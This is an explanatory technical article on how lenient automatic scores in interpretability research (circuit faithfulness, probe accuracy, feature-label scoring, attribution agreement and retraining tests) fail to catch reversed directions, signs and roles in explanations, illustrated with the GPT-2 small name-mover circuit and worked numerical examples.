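# How lenient scoring hides errors of direction, sign and role in interpretability evaluations

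## What interpretability scores measure and what they can leave out

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its explanations include lists of the parts that carry out a task, short descriptions of when one part is active, classifiers that read some property from the model's internal numbers, and written accounts of a mechanism. Researchers often have thousands of explanations to check, so they rely on automatic scores. Many of those scores stay high when an explanation identifies the right part of the model but gets its effect backwards.

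A score that depends only on whether a component matters to a task can miss errors about the component's effect. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 components, two of which, numbered 10.7 and 11.10, make "Mary" less likely. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to describe the mechanism from memory. GPT-5 listed 10.7 and gave its published name, "negative name mover", but described it as lowering the score of "John", which would make "Mary" more likely. This description would still get full marks on such a score, because 10.7 matters a good deal to the task.

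A score is lenient about an error if it stays high when the error is present, and strict if it falls. The same score can be strict about one error and lenient about another, so each term applies only with respect to a particular error.

### Components, circuits and ablation

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. The label 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10. Every head adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model turns that total into a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

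For the running example, the useful quantity is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

To learn what a head contributes, researchers ablate it: they replace its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and see what changes. The last variant is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate its advantage with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Moving activations from one run to the other changes the landmark but not the language or grammar, whereas zeroing removes everything the component carried. Wang and colleagues patched in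 activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped when they patched heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so these heads promote the right answer, but it rose when they patched 10.7 and 11.10.

The quantity measured determines whether a test detects such a suppressing head. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran the test in reverse, starting from a corrupted sentence and restoring one head at a time. On the corrupted sentence, the model gave the correct name from the original sentence a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a suppressing head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, and the effect of head 11.10 fell below their detection threshold. They found both heads when they used the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

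Ablation can also understate a component's role, so a small change after ablation is weak evidence that the component does nothing. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Circuits are usually scored on faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The 26 heads, for example, keep 87% of the logit difference. The calculation compares the circuit's output with the full model's and uses no description of what any head does, so an author could swap the written roles of heads 9.9 and 10.7 without changing the score.

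### Features, probes and judges

Heads are large units, and one activation vector usually carries many kinds of information at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. One feature might be active only where a name has just occurred for the second time, and its label would then be "repeated personal name". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scoring procedure, in which one language model writes the label from examples and another uses only the label to predict where the feature will be active in fresh text. The score measures how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity, and detection, fuzzing and simulation are versions of it. The paper examines reliability, meaning whether scores repeat when the text sample or the labelling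 model changes. Leniency is a separate problem, because a score could repeat exactly and still miss every label that reverses a direction, sign or role.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from activations, such as whether the repeated name in a sentence was mentioned first or second. Its simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy depends on what counts as right. GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. When Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let the model generate its answer freely on their own set of such sentences in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, accuracy was 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The sentence sets also differ, so the definition of accuracy may not explain the whole gap, but comparing the three numbers still requires checking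 how each paper defines a correct answer.

Probes used as detectors usually output a score for how suspicious each case is, so two other measures matter, AUROC and the false positive rate. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.1 means that the probe separates the cases well but ranks them in reverse. Flipping its output would give a detector with an AUROC of 0.9, but anyone who doesn't know the ranking is reversed will trust the probe in the wrong cases. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the probe flags at a chosen threshold. Neither measure shows which property the probe has learned. A probe for truth can pass its test by detecting something that was only correlated with truth in the test data.

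Language models, called LLM judges in this role, now often grade free-form explanations by comparing them with a reference answer. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had two judges score descriptions of components as 0, 1 or 2. A description earns 1, which is partial credit, if it captures the main role but is incomplete or includes a false claim about the mechanism. It earns 0 if it contradicts the reference. GPT-5's description of 10.7 correctly says that the head lowers the logit of a name, and at which position, but it gives the wrong name. One judge could reasonably score this 1, as a false detail, and another 0, as a contradiction. Averaging hides further differences. After scores are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, a mean of 0.5 can come from a set in which every description earned partial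 credit, or from one in which half earned full credit and half earned none.

### Errors of direction, sign and role

A direction error reverses an order or a relation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) isolates this error with 80 artificial features, each strongly active on one kind of scene, moderately active on another and silent on a third. Each feature has a correct and an incorrect explanation of similar length, which differ only on which of the two active scenes activates the feature more. Scores that sort inputs into active and inactive, and scores modelled on fuzzing, ranked the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. Both explanations predict the same pattern of active and inactive scenes, so a yes-or-no comparison cannot distinguish them.

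"Direction" also has a technical sense in this field. An activation direction is a vector in the space of a model's activations that researchers associate with some concept. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model by adding such a vector, scaled to length one and multiplied by a coefficient α, to its activations at every token. The size of α sets how far the activations move, and its sign sets which way they move along the vector's line. An explanation can therefore identify the activation direction for refusal exactly and still be wrong about which sign of α makes the model refuse.

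That last mistake is a sign error, in which the explanation is wrong about whether something raises or lowers a quantity. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) separates predicting how much steering will change a behaviour from predicting whether the behaviour increases or decreases, and treats the second as harder.

Some common procedures deliberately discard the sign of an effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) includes a component in the circuit if the absolute value of its effect passes a threshold, and *The Validation Gap* (2025) ranks connections by absolute attribution score, an estimate of their effect. This is sensible for finding components, since a search for only helpful ones would leave out heads like 10.7. But the resulting list doesn't show whether each entry's effect is positive or negative,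 so a score that only checks which entries are on the list cannot catch a sign error.

A claim about sign also has to specify its quantity and its inputs, or it can't be marked right or wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context, the head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect by their measure, and it improves the model's predictions overall. So "10.7 hurts performance" is true on the Mary-and-John sentences but false on web text in general.

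A description contains a role error when it names the right component or concept but gives it the wrong function or attaches it to the wrong party. Two clear examples come from the published circuit for the same task in Pythia-160M, another small language model, which Haklay and colleagues reproduce. Heads 9.5 and 8.9 both attend from the end of the sentence to earlier tokens and lower those tokens' logits. Head 9.5 lowers the logit of the right name, which harms the answer, while head 8.9 lowers the logit of the wrong name, which helps. "Suppresses a name that has already appeared" describes both heads, so a judge who accepts that phrase has not tested whether the explanation identifies which name is suppressed, and that determines whether the head helps or harms the answer.

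GPT-5's description of 10.7 makes a role error by picking the wrong name, and this entails a sign error about the logit difference. The two errors do not always occur together. Lowering "Mary" and raising "John" change the logit difference in the same direction, so a score based on that difference can detect a wrong sign but cannot show which name's logit changed. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

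### Structured and scattered error

An evaluator needs to know which cases an explanation gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose two explanations each mispredict 20 of 100 test sentences, so both score 80%. One explanation's errors are random, while the other is wrong on every sentence that contains a negation and right on all the rest, which is a structured failure.

The two explanations differ in accuracy once the mix of sentences changes. If half of the sentences in actual use contain a negation, the explanation with scattered mistakes stays near 80%, while the one that fails on negated sentences drops to 50%. If a monitor checks three paraphrases of each sentence and takes the majority verdict, independent errors at a rate of 20% produce a wrong verdict in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, of cases. The structured failure still produces a wrong verdict on every negated sentence,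 as long as the paraphrases keep the negation, so anyone who learns the pattern can get past the monitor. However, an evaluator who finds the pattern can correct it by reversing the reading on negated sentences, which isn't possible with scattered mistakes.

The Mary-and-John task provides a real example. The summary "GPT-2 small outputs the name that is not the subject of the last clause" holds for 99.3% of the ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues then inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The summary's failures cluster in one kind of text, which the original test set did not contain.

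When evaluators know beforehand which kind of case is suspect, the remedy is to score it separately. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) does this for circuits, measuring agreement between circuit and model separately on prompts the model answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong.

### What a reversed explanation does in practice

People want explanations of models partly so they can monitor a running system for deception, audit a model before release, or edit out a behaviour. For these uses a reversed explanation can be worse than none, because the user does the opposite of what is needed. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), for example, applies circuit scores to refusal and to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and counts a circuit as faithful once it recovers 85% of the difference between two conditions. Suppose an engineer thought a head in such a refusal circuit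 promotes refusal when it actually suppresses it. The circuit would still pass the 85% threshold, but strengthening the head would make the model refuse less often.

Direction errors cause harm when auditors set a threshold on a feature's activation. An auditor might believe that a feature is most active on instructions for making a weapon and moderately active on news reports about weapons. If the order is the reverse, a high threshold meant to catch the instructions will catch the news reports and miss the instructions.

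*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes people who rely on interpretability scores for safety claims among those affected by inflated scores. When their two judges disagree, Khan and colleagues keep the lower mark, reasoning that too much credit for a false claim about a mechanism does more harm than too little for an incomplete one. That rule helps only if at least one judge notices the error.

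## Finding out which errors a score cannot see

An evaluator can learn what a score misses by deliberately making a correct explanation wrong. The evaluator writes the explanation in separate fields, changes one field so that the claim becomes false, and recomputes the score to see whether it falls.

This example uses an invented feature whose behaviour researchers already know. It is active on English text about weapons, more strongly on instructions than on news reports. It responds to what the user wrote, and it makes the model more likely to refuse. A planted error is a mistake the evaluator inserts deliberately, and each one below changes a single field.

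| Field | True claim | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Weapons | Medicines |
| Order | More active on instructions than on news reports | More active on news reports than on instructions |
| Sign | Raises the chance of a refusal | Lowers the chance of a refusal |
| Role | Responds to the user's text | Responds to the model's own reply |
| Range of inputs | English text | Text in any language |

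Let e be the explanation, T an alteration such as reversing the sign, and s(e) the score. The score is blind to T on e if s(T(e)) = s(e). Blindness is the extreme case of leniency. A score that drops from 0.90 to 0.89 after a sign reversal is not blind, but nobody would act on so small a drop, so the drop, s(e) − s(T(e)), is worth recording for every field.

The evaluator also needs to test a harmless change, such as a paraphrase, because scores that involve a language model vary between runs. If paraphrasing moves a score by 0.03, a fall of 0.02 after reversing a sign is weak evidence that the score detected the error. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) likewise requires a score to react to disruption and stay steady under minor noise. It checks these requirements with two deliberately useless scores. One always returns the same number, so it never reacts to a damaged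 explanation. The other returns random numbers, so it often falls after a planted error but moves just as much after a harmless change.

### Planted errors in practice

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran a procedure of this kind on 18 scores for descriptions of single units, such as neurons. They planted errors in how broad the concept is. One alteration deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of units on which it fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if that share exceeded 90% for both alterations, on both real and simulated units.

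Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, here the share of a unit's active inputs that contain the concept, fell for 98.66% of real units when labels were removed but for none when labels were added. The paper's example is a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" gets perfect recall because every pet is an animal. It scores 0.5 on intersection over union because only three of the six animals are pets.

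AUROC also did badly with added labels, falling for only 59.18% of units, because units are rarely active. If a unit is active on 1 input in 1,000, doubling the labels creates a false alarm on only about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining inputs, which barely changes the score.

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary conditions, and passing them does not show that a score can detect errors in the order of activations. F1 and intersection over union first convert each activation to active or inactive, so swapping the strongest activations with the moderate ones leaves both scores unchanged, as long as both groups count as active.

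A coarser test replaces the whole explanation. When *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shuffled the explanations of 50 features, the balanced accuracy of a detection score fell from 0.803 to 0.504, where guessing gives 0.5. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses explanations to predict a model's outputs. When it replaced the real explanations with uninformative ones, the fit for SHAP, a widely used method for rating inputs, fell from 0.798 to −0.416. Drops this large show that both scores depend on the explanations. But these replacements change every field at once, so they can't show whether reversing a sign alone would lower the score.

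### Operations that discard the error

A score often fails to detect an error because one arithmetic step gives a right claim and a wrong claim the same value. An evaluator can look for such steps in the scoring code before running anything.

| Operation | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | Effects of +0.4 and −0.4 both become 0.4 | Reversed sign |
| Folding a result a into max(a, 1 − a) | Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1 both become 0.9 | Reversed reading |
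| Squared correlation | Correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 both become 0.64 | Reversed sign |
| Cap at 1 | Recoveries of 1.0 and 1.4 both become 1.0 | Missing suppressing component |
| Top-k overlap | The lists A, B, C and C, B, A share 3 of 3 entries | Reversed order |
| On/off threshold at 1 | Activations 9, 4, 0 and 4, 9, 0 both become on, on, off | Reversed order |
| Averaging | Effects of +0.5 and −0.5 average 0, as do 0 and 0 | Sign that depends on the input |
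| Half marks | 80 right and 20 unrelated average 0.80, as do 60 right and 40 reversed | Reversals traded for other errors |

If one step in a score gives two different claims the same value, no later step can tell them apart, so the order of the steps matters. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a faithfulness measure that correlates the absolute size of each input's rating with the absolute change in the prediction. Flipping the sign of every rating doesn't change that correlation. The paper also measures whether pairs of models that agree on the most important input shift their predictions the same way when that input changes. This compares the models with each other, so it doesn't test the sign in the explanation either.

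By contrast, the effect-size error in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) subtracts the measured effect from the claimed one before taking the absolute value. A claimed effect of +0.4 and a measured effect of −0.4 give an error of 0.8. Taking the absolute values before subtracting would give an error of 0.

Squared correlation needs similar care because people often write it as R², which is also the name of a stricter measure. The stricter R² is 1 minus a ratio, the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. Suppose the true values are +1 and −1 and the explanation predicts −1 and +1. The squared correlation is 1, but the stricter R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. This is how the fit for SHAP could fall below zero.

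*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a common measure of how much of an effect a component recovers can rise far above 1 or fall below 0, which complicates analysis. It points to a recent alternative that stays between 0 and 1. If simple clipping produces that bound, though, an overshoot gets the same score as a perfect result, and a reversed effect gets the same score as no effect. Capping a circuit's faithfulness score causes the same problem.

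A test that uses a threshold cannot show whether an explanation distinguishes high activation from low. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* identifies this weakness in earlier ways of checking feature labels. A threshold or a folded accuracy can still be the right choice. For example, if the two classes have arbitrary names, folding only allows for the names being swapped. But a folded result does not establish which class is which, and it is a mistake to use the reading as though it did.

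### The price of a reversal

Unlike most of the rules in the table, half marks detect a reversed sign in a single explanation, because its mark drops from 1 to 0.5. But marks for different errors can add up to the same total, and the total then doesn't show which errors occurred.

Suppose a grader gives 1 for the right concept and sign, 0.5 for the right concept with the sign reversed, and 0 for anything else. Explainer A describes 100 features and gets 80 right. Its other 20 descriptions are unrelated to the features. Explainer B gets 60 right and names the right concept with the wrong sign for the other 40. B scores 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80, the same as A.

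| | Right | Reversed | Unrelated | Half marks | Exact scoring | −1 per reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Explainer B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The tie occurs only because a reversal is worth 0.5 marks. If it were worth w marks, B's average would be 0.60 + 0.40w, so B would be ahead for any w above 0.5.

The right value of w depends on how people will use the explanations. Suppose an engineer strengthens or weakens each feature according to its stated sign. If acting on a reversed sign does as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, and acting on an unrelated description has no effect, A yields a net benefit of 80 and B a net benefit of 20. Scoring each reversed sign as −1 gives the same totals. Someone who only wants to know which features concern weapons would prefer B, since it names the right concept every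 time. No single average serves both users, so an evaluator should publish the three counts (correct, reversed and unrelated). The same applies to half marks from an LLM judge.

### Measures of agreement between input ratings

Much of this came up earlier in work on input attributions, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to one prediction. In a model that decides on loans, the inputs might be income, debt and past bankruptcy. In this literature, "features" means these inputs rather than features inside a network.

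For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of these, 21 counted different top inputs as disagreement, 19 counted different signs and 18 counted a different order. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one explanation and against it under another. That person would have trusted the model given the first explanation but not the second.

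Krishna and colleagues built a graded set of measures from these answers. Each measure compares two lists of the k inputs with the largest ratings in absolute value. Feature agreement is the share of the k inputs that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

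Here is an invented example for a loan denial with k = 3, where a positive rating means that the input favoured denial.

| Position | Reference | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy, +0.50 | Bankruptcy, −0.45 |
| 2 | Income, −0.30 | Debt, +0.30 |
| 3 | Debt, +0.20 | Income, −0.25 |

Both lists contain the same three inputs, so feature agreement is 3/3. Only bankruptcy keeps its position, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and debt keep their signs, so sign agreement is 2/3. No input keeps both its position and its sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. An evaluator who reported only feature agreement would show a perfect match for an explanation that is wrong about whether bankruptcy helped or hurt the applicant.

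A low sign agreement can also come from picking the wrong inputs, because an input missing from one list counts as a failure. To separate the two causes, divide sign agreement by feature agreement, which gives the share of correctly picked inputs that also have the right sign. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) scored several methods against a known answer for a simple credit model. Random ratings had a feature agreement of 0.149 and a sign agreement of 0.076, so about half of their signs were right on the inputs they shared with the reference, as expected by chance. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one case, scored 0.910 on both measures, so its signs were right wherever it picked the right input. Its rank agreement was only 0.682 because it put some of those inputs in the wrong order, an error that the other two measures miss.

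Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, because both methods can make the same mistake. On images, Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92. The two methods gave opposite signs to about 3% of the image regions that both ranked highly, and it is impossible to tell from the comparison which one was wrong.

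### Signs in retraining tests

Most models have no known correct explanation to compare with, so evaluators often delete the inputs that an explanation rates highly and measure the effect. In remove and retrain (ROAR), they blank out the highest-rated pixels in every image, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy. Low accuracy should mean that the explanation method found the pixels that matter. When Hooker and colleagues introduced the test in 2019, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

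Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced much of this puzzle to the treatment of signs in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025). They deleted 90% of the pixels in MNIST images of handwritten digits and retrained the model. Its accuracy was 78.62% after random deletion and 97.02% after deletion guided by Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. Since the test counts a larger drop in accuracy as better, a well-founded method looked much worse than random deletion.

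The distortion came from keeping the signs. ROAR deletes pixels starting with the highest signed rating, so pixels with large negative ratings survive, and they can carry a lot of information. Suppose a stroke occurs in both 1s and 7s, and the model treats it as evidence for a 1. The stroke then has a positive rating in pictures of a 1, where ROAR deletes it, and a negative rating in pictures of a 7, where it stays. Every picture that still has the stroke is a 7, so the new model can learn the answer from it. Cai and colleagues prove that under mild conditions such shared evidence becomes more informative after the deletion.

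A pixel can get a negative rating while raising the logit of the correct class. If there are only two classes, "7" (correct) and "1", and their logits start equal, a pixel that adds 0.5 to the logit for "7" and 2 to the logit for "1" lowers the probability of "7" from 0.50 to about 0.18. So the claim that the pixel favours "7" is true of the logit but false of the probability.

Cai and colleagues propose two fixes. The first deletes pixels by the absolute size of their ratings, so it also removes strong negative evidence. To save computation, they retrained only the model's last layer, and accuracy on MNIST fell to 11.35% with Integrated Gradients, compared with 32.87% with random deletion. The second fix keeps the highest-rated 10% of pixels and deletes the rest, so higher accuracy is better. Integrated Gradients scored highest on this test for all three image datasets. Retraining only the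 last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the training passes, made this second test about 100 times faster.

Both repairs measure whether a method finds relevant pixels, not whether its signs are right. Deletion by absolute size cannot detect a reversal of every sign, because the order of deletion stays the same. For the test that keeps the top 10%, the published results already include the experiment of reversing every sign. After the reversal, the test would keep the 10% of pixels originally rated lowest, which are the pixels ROAR leaves when it deletes the top 90%.

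| Accuracy after retraining | Random pixels | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, all signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.62% | 98.99% | 97.02% |
| CIFAR10 | 63.34% | 83.86% | 79.54% |
| STL10 | 60.19% | 71.99% | 60.66% |

On MNIST, reversing every sign lowers the score by only 2 percentage points, and the explanation still scores far above random pixels. The reversal brings it down to the random level only on STL10. Evaluators therefore can't rely on this test to catch sign errors, even though it ranks methods more sensibly than ROAR does.

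### Adding the sign to a perturbation test

Perturbation tests avoid retraining. The evaluator replaces inputs with their average values, a few at a time in order of rating, and tracks the model's score for a class. Early drops in that score count in the explanation's favour.

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, showed that this procedure misjudges explanations of small changes. The standard example is the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a slight increase in an input. If a model's output is 2x, its gradient is +2. Replacing x = 1 with an average of 0 lowers the output by 2, and the test counts the gradient as right. Replacing x = −1 with 0 raises the output by 2, and the test counts the gradient as wrong, even though it is still correct.

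Their measure multiplies each change in the output by the sign of the rating and by the sign of the change in the input. In the first case the input and the output both fall, which gives (+1) × (−1) × (−2) = 2. In the second both rise, which gives (+1) × (+1) × 2 = 2. A reversed rating would give −2 in either case.

Iselborn and colleagues compared the two measures on 4,744 configurations of seven attribution methods. They used credit records and images of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each. The gradient is a correct explanation of the linear models, yet it did only about as well as random numbers on the plain test, and much better than the other methods on the directed measure.

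Iselborn and colleagues also compared their measure with Infidelity, an established score that averages the squared gap between predicted and actual changes over many random perturbations. Low Infidelity is good, so a negative correlation means agreement. Excluding LIME, the correlations ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 across the four models. For LIME they were −0.83 and −0.64 on two models but −0.07 and +0.70 on the others. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to outliers and the narrow spread of Infidelity values. That is plausible, but on this evidence the two scores are not interchangeable. The directed measure needs much less computation, with 40 model evaluations per image against 640 and a median speedup of 9.91.

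The benefit was smaller on images, where the test replaces many pixels at once. It adds up their ratings before taking the sign, so ratings of +3 and −3 in the same region cancel. The directed measure also suits only claims about the effect of a small increase in an input. Methods such as SHAP instead explain how a case differs from a reference case, and on the linear credit model the measure often scored one such method below random numbers. An explanation should therefore state whether its sign refers to a small increase in the input or to a difference from a reference.

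The final score can miss a planted sign reversal. It compares the results of replacing inputs from the highest rating down with the results of the opposite order. If the order follows the signed ratings, reversing every sign swaps the two orders and also flips the sign of every product, so the two effects cancel. Suppose a model's output is 2x − y, the ratings are +2 and −1, and both inputs go from 1 to 0. The first product is 2 when the highest rating goes first and 1 in the opposite order, a difference of 1. After the reversal, the first products are −1 and −2, and the difference is still 1. Ordering the inputs by the absolute size of their ratings avoids this, because the order stays fixed while the products change sign.

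## Scoring a circuit: suppressing components, averages and the model's mistakes

Opposite effects can also cancel out in faithfulness, the usual score for a circuit, because it compares one total with another. The standard formula is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour, usually as a logit difference. m(N) is its value for the full model, m(∅) with every component ablated, and m(C) with everything outside the circuit C ablated. The evaluator runs the test prompts through all three versions, averages m for each and puts the averages into the formula. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's average.

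Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% they reported for their 26 heads with a simpler ratio, m(C)/m(N), which leaves out the empty circuit's score. The two formulas give the same result when m(∅) is 0. If the full model scores 5, the circuit 4 and the empty circuit 1, the simpler ratio gives 0.80 and the formula above gives 0.75.

### Components that lower the total

In an invented example, a model has three components that add +6, +3 and −4 to the logit difference. The full model scores 5 and the empty circuit scores 0.

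| Circuit | m(C) | f | f capped at 1 | Distance of f from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6, +3 | 9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| +6 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| +6, +3, −4 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

If higher scores are better, the circuit that leaves out only the suppressing component ranks first. Capping scores at 1 makes all three circuits look perfect. Scoring by distance from 1 ranks the complete circuit first, but it also ranks the one-component circuit above the two-component circuit, because leaving out the +3 partly offsets leaving out the −4.

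That kind of compensation can be exact. With contributions of +4, +3, +1 and −3, the full model again scores 5, and so does a circuit containing only +4 and +1. This circuit's faithfulness is 1.0, although it omits two of the three strongest effects. The complete circuit also scores 1.0, so an evaluator can't use the score to choose between them.

GPT-2 small has components of both kinds. Wang and colleagues kept the two suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, in their circuit. Dropping them would probably raise the circuit's faithfulness score above 87%, and could bring it closer to 100%. A search that optimizes only for faithfulness may therefore leave them out.

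A circuit for refusal could omit a head that works against refusing. Later training could strengthen that head and weaken the model's refusals, and a developer who monitored only the listed components might see no change.

### Averaging over prompts

Errors on different prompts can cancel, just as the effects of different components can. Suppose the full model scores 5 on every prompt, and the circuit scores 10 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Faithfulness is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second, but the circuit's average score is 5, the same as the full model's, so the reported faithfulness is 1.

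Taking the distance from 1 doesn't help if the averaging comes first. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as a ratio of averages over prompts, so the distance here is |1 − 1| = 0. Taking the distance on each prompt and then averaging would give 1, which is as bad a score as a circuit that does nothing would get.

Scores for real circuits vary this much between prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the Mary-and-John circuit prompt by prompt in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many single prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

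Averaging the percentages of single prompts is a poor remedy, because dividing by a number close to zero produces huge outliers. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.05, or 98%. The average of the two ratios is (75% + 1,000%)/2, or 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. When Miller and colleagues switched to the second, the circuit's score rose substantially. A safer figure is the average absolute gap between circuit and model, divided by the model's average, because opposite errors can't cancel. In this example the gaps are 1 and 0.9, so the figure is 0.95/2.05, or 46%.

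Some methods for finding circuits remove components whose effects vary between prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a public competition that estimated the effect of every connection on repeated resamples of the training prompts. The entry dropped connections that raised the correct answer in one sample and lowered it in another, and it did especially well on closeness to the full model's average. But a connection whose effect changes sign with the input may explain why a model refuses a request in one wording and complies in another, so the list of dropped connections is worth keeping when such a circuit is used to study unsafe behaviour.

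### CPR and CMD

The MIB benchmark, which the competition used, scores methods that rank components by importance. The evaluator keeps the top 0.1% of connections, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and computes faithfulness at each size. Two summaries describe the resulting curve. If k is the share of connections kept and C_k the circuit of that size, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

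CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. CPR rewards positive effects without limit, while CMD penalises a circuit for falling short of the full model and for overshooting it.

Overshooting is common. A method whose circuits all matched the full model exactly would have a CPR of about 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that averages 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results for all 11. On the Mary-and-John task in Google's Gemma-2 language model, the new method reached 3.54.

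Large circuits dominate both measures. Edin and colleagues compute the area from ten sizes joined by straight lines, which gives the circuit with half of the connections 40% of the weight and the four circuits with 1% or less a combined 1.4%. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1 and contributes 0.25, so a ranking whose smaller circuits all have a faithfulness of 0 still has a CPR of 0.25. Random rankings in their tests scored between 0.25 and 0.32. A CPR of 3.54 means that the nine smaller circuits had a weighted average faithfulness of about (3.54 − 0.25)/0.749, or 4.4, and most of that came from circuits far too large for a person to read.

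The two measures also treat signs differently. The evaluator ranks components from the most positive effect to the most negative for CPR, but by absolute size for CMD. Suppose a method gets every sign wrong in the model with contributions of +6, +3 and −4. For CPR, the order changes from +6, +3, −4 to −4, +3, +6. Faithfulness at the three sizes goes from 1.2, 1.8 and 1.0 to −0.8, −0.2 and 1.0, and the average falls from 1.33 to 0. For CMD, the order doesn't change, so the score doesn't either.

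This difference also means that one row on a leaderboard can describe two sets of circuits. An entry that combined several ranking methods had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The two scores must come from different curves, because a curve with an average height of 2.43 is on average at least 1.43 away from 1. The circuits that beat the model therefore contain different components from the circuits that match it.

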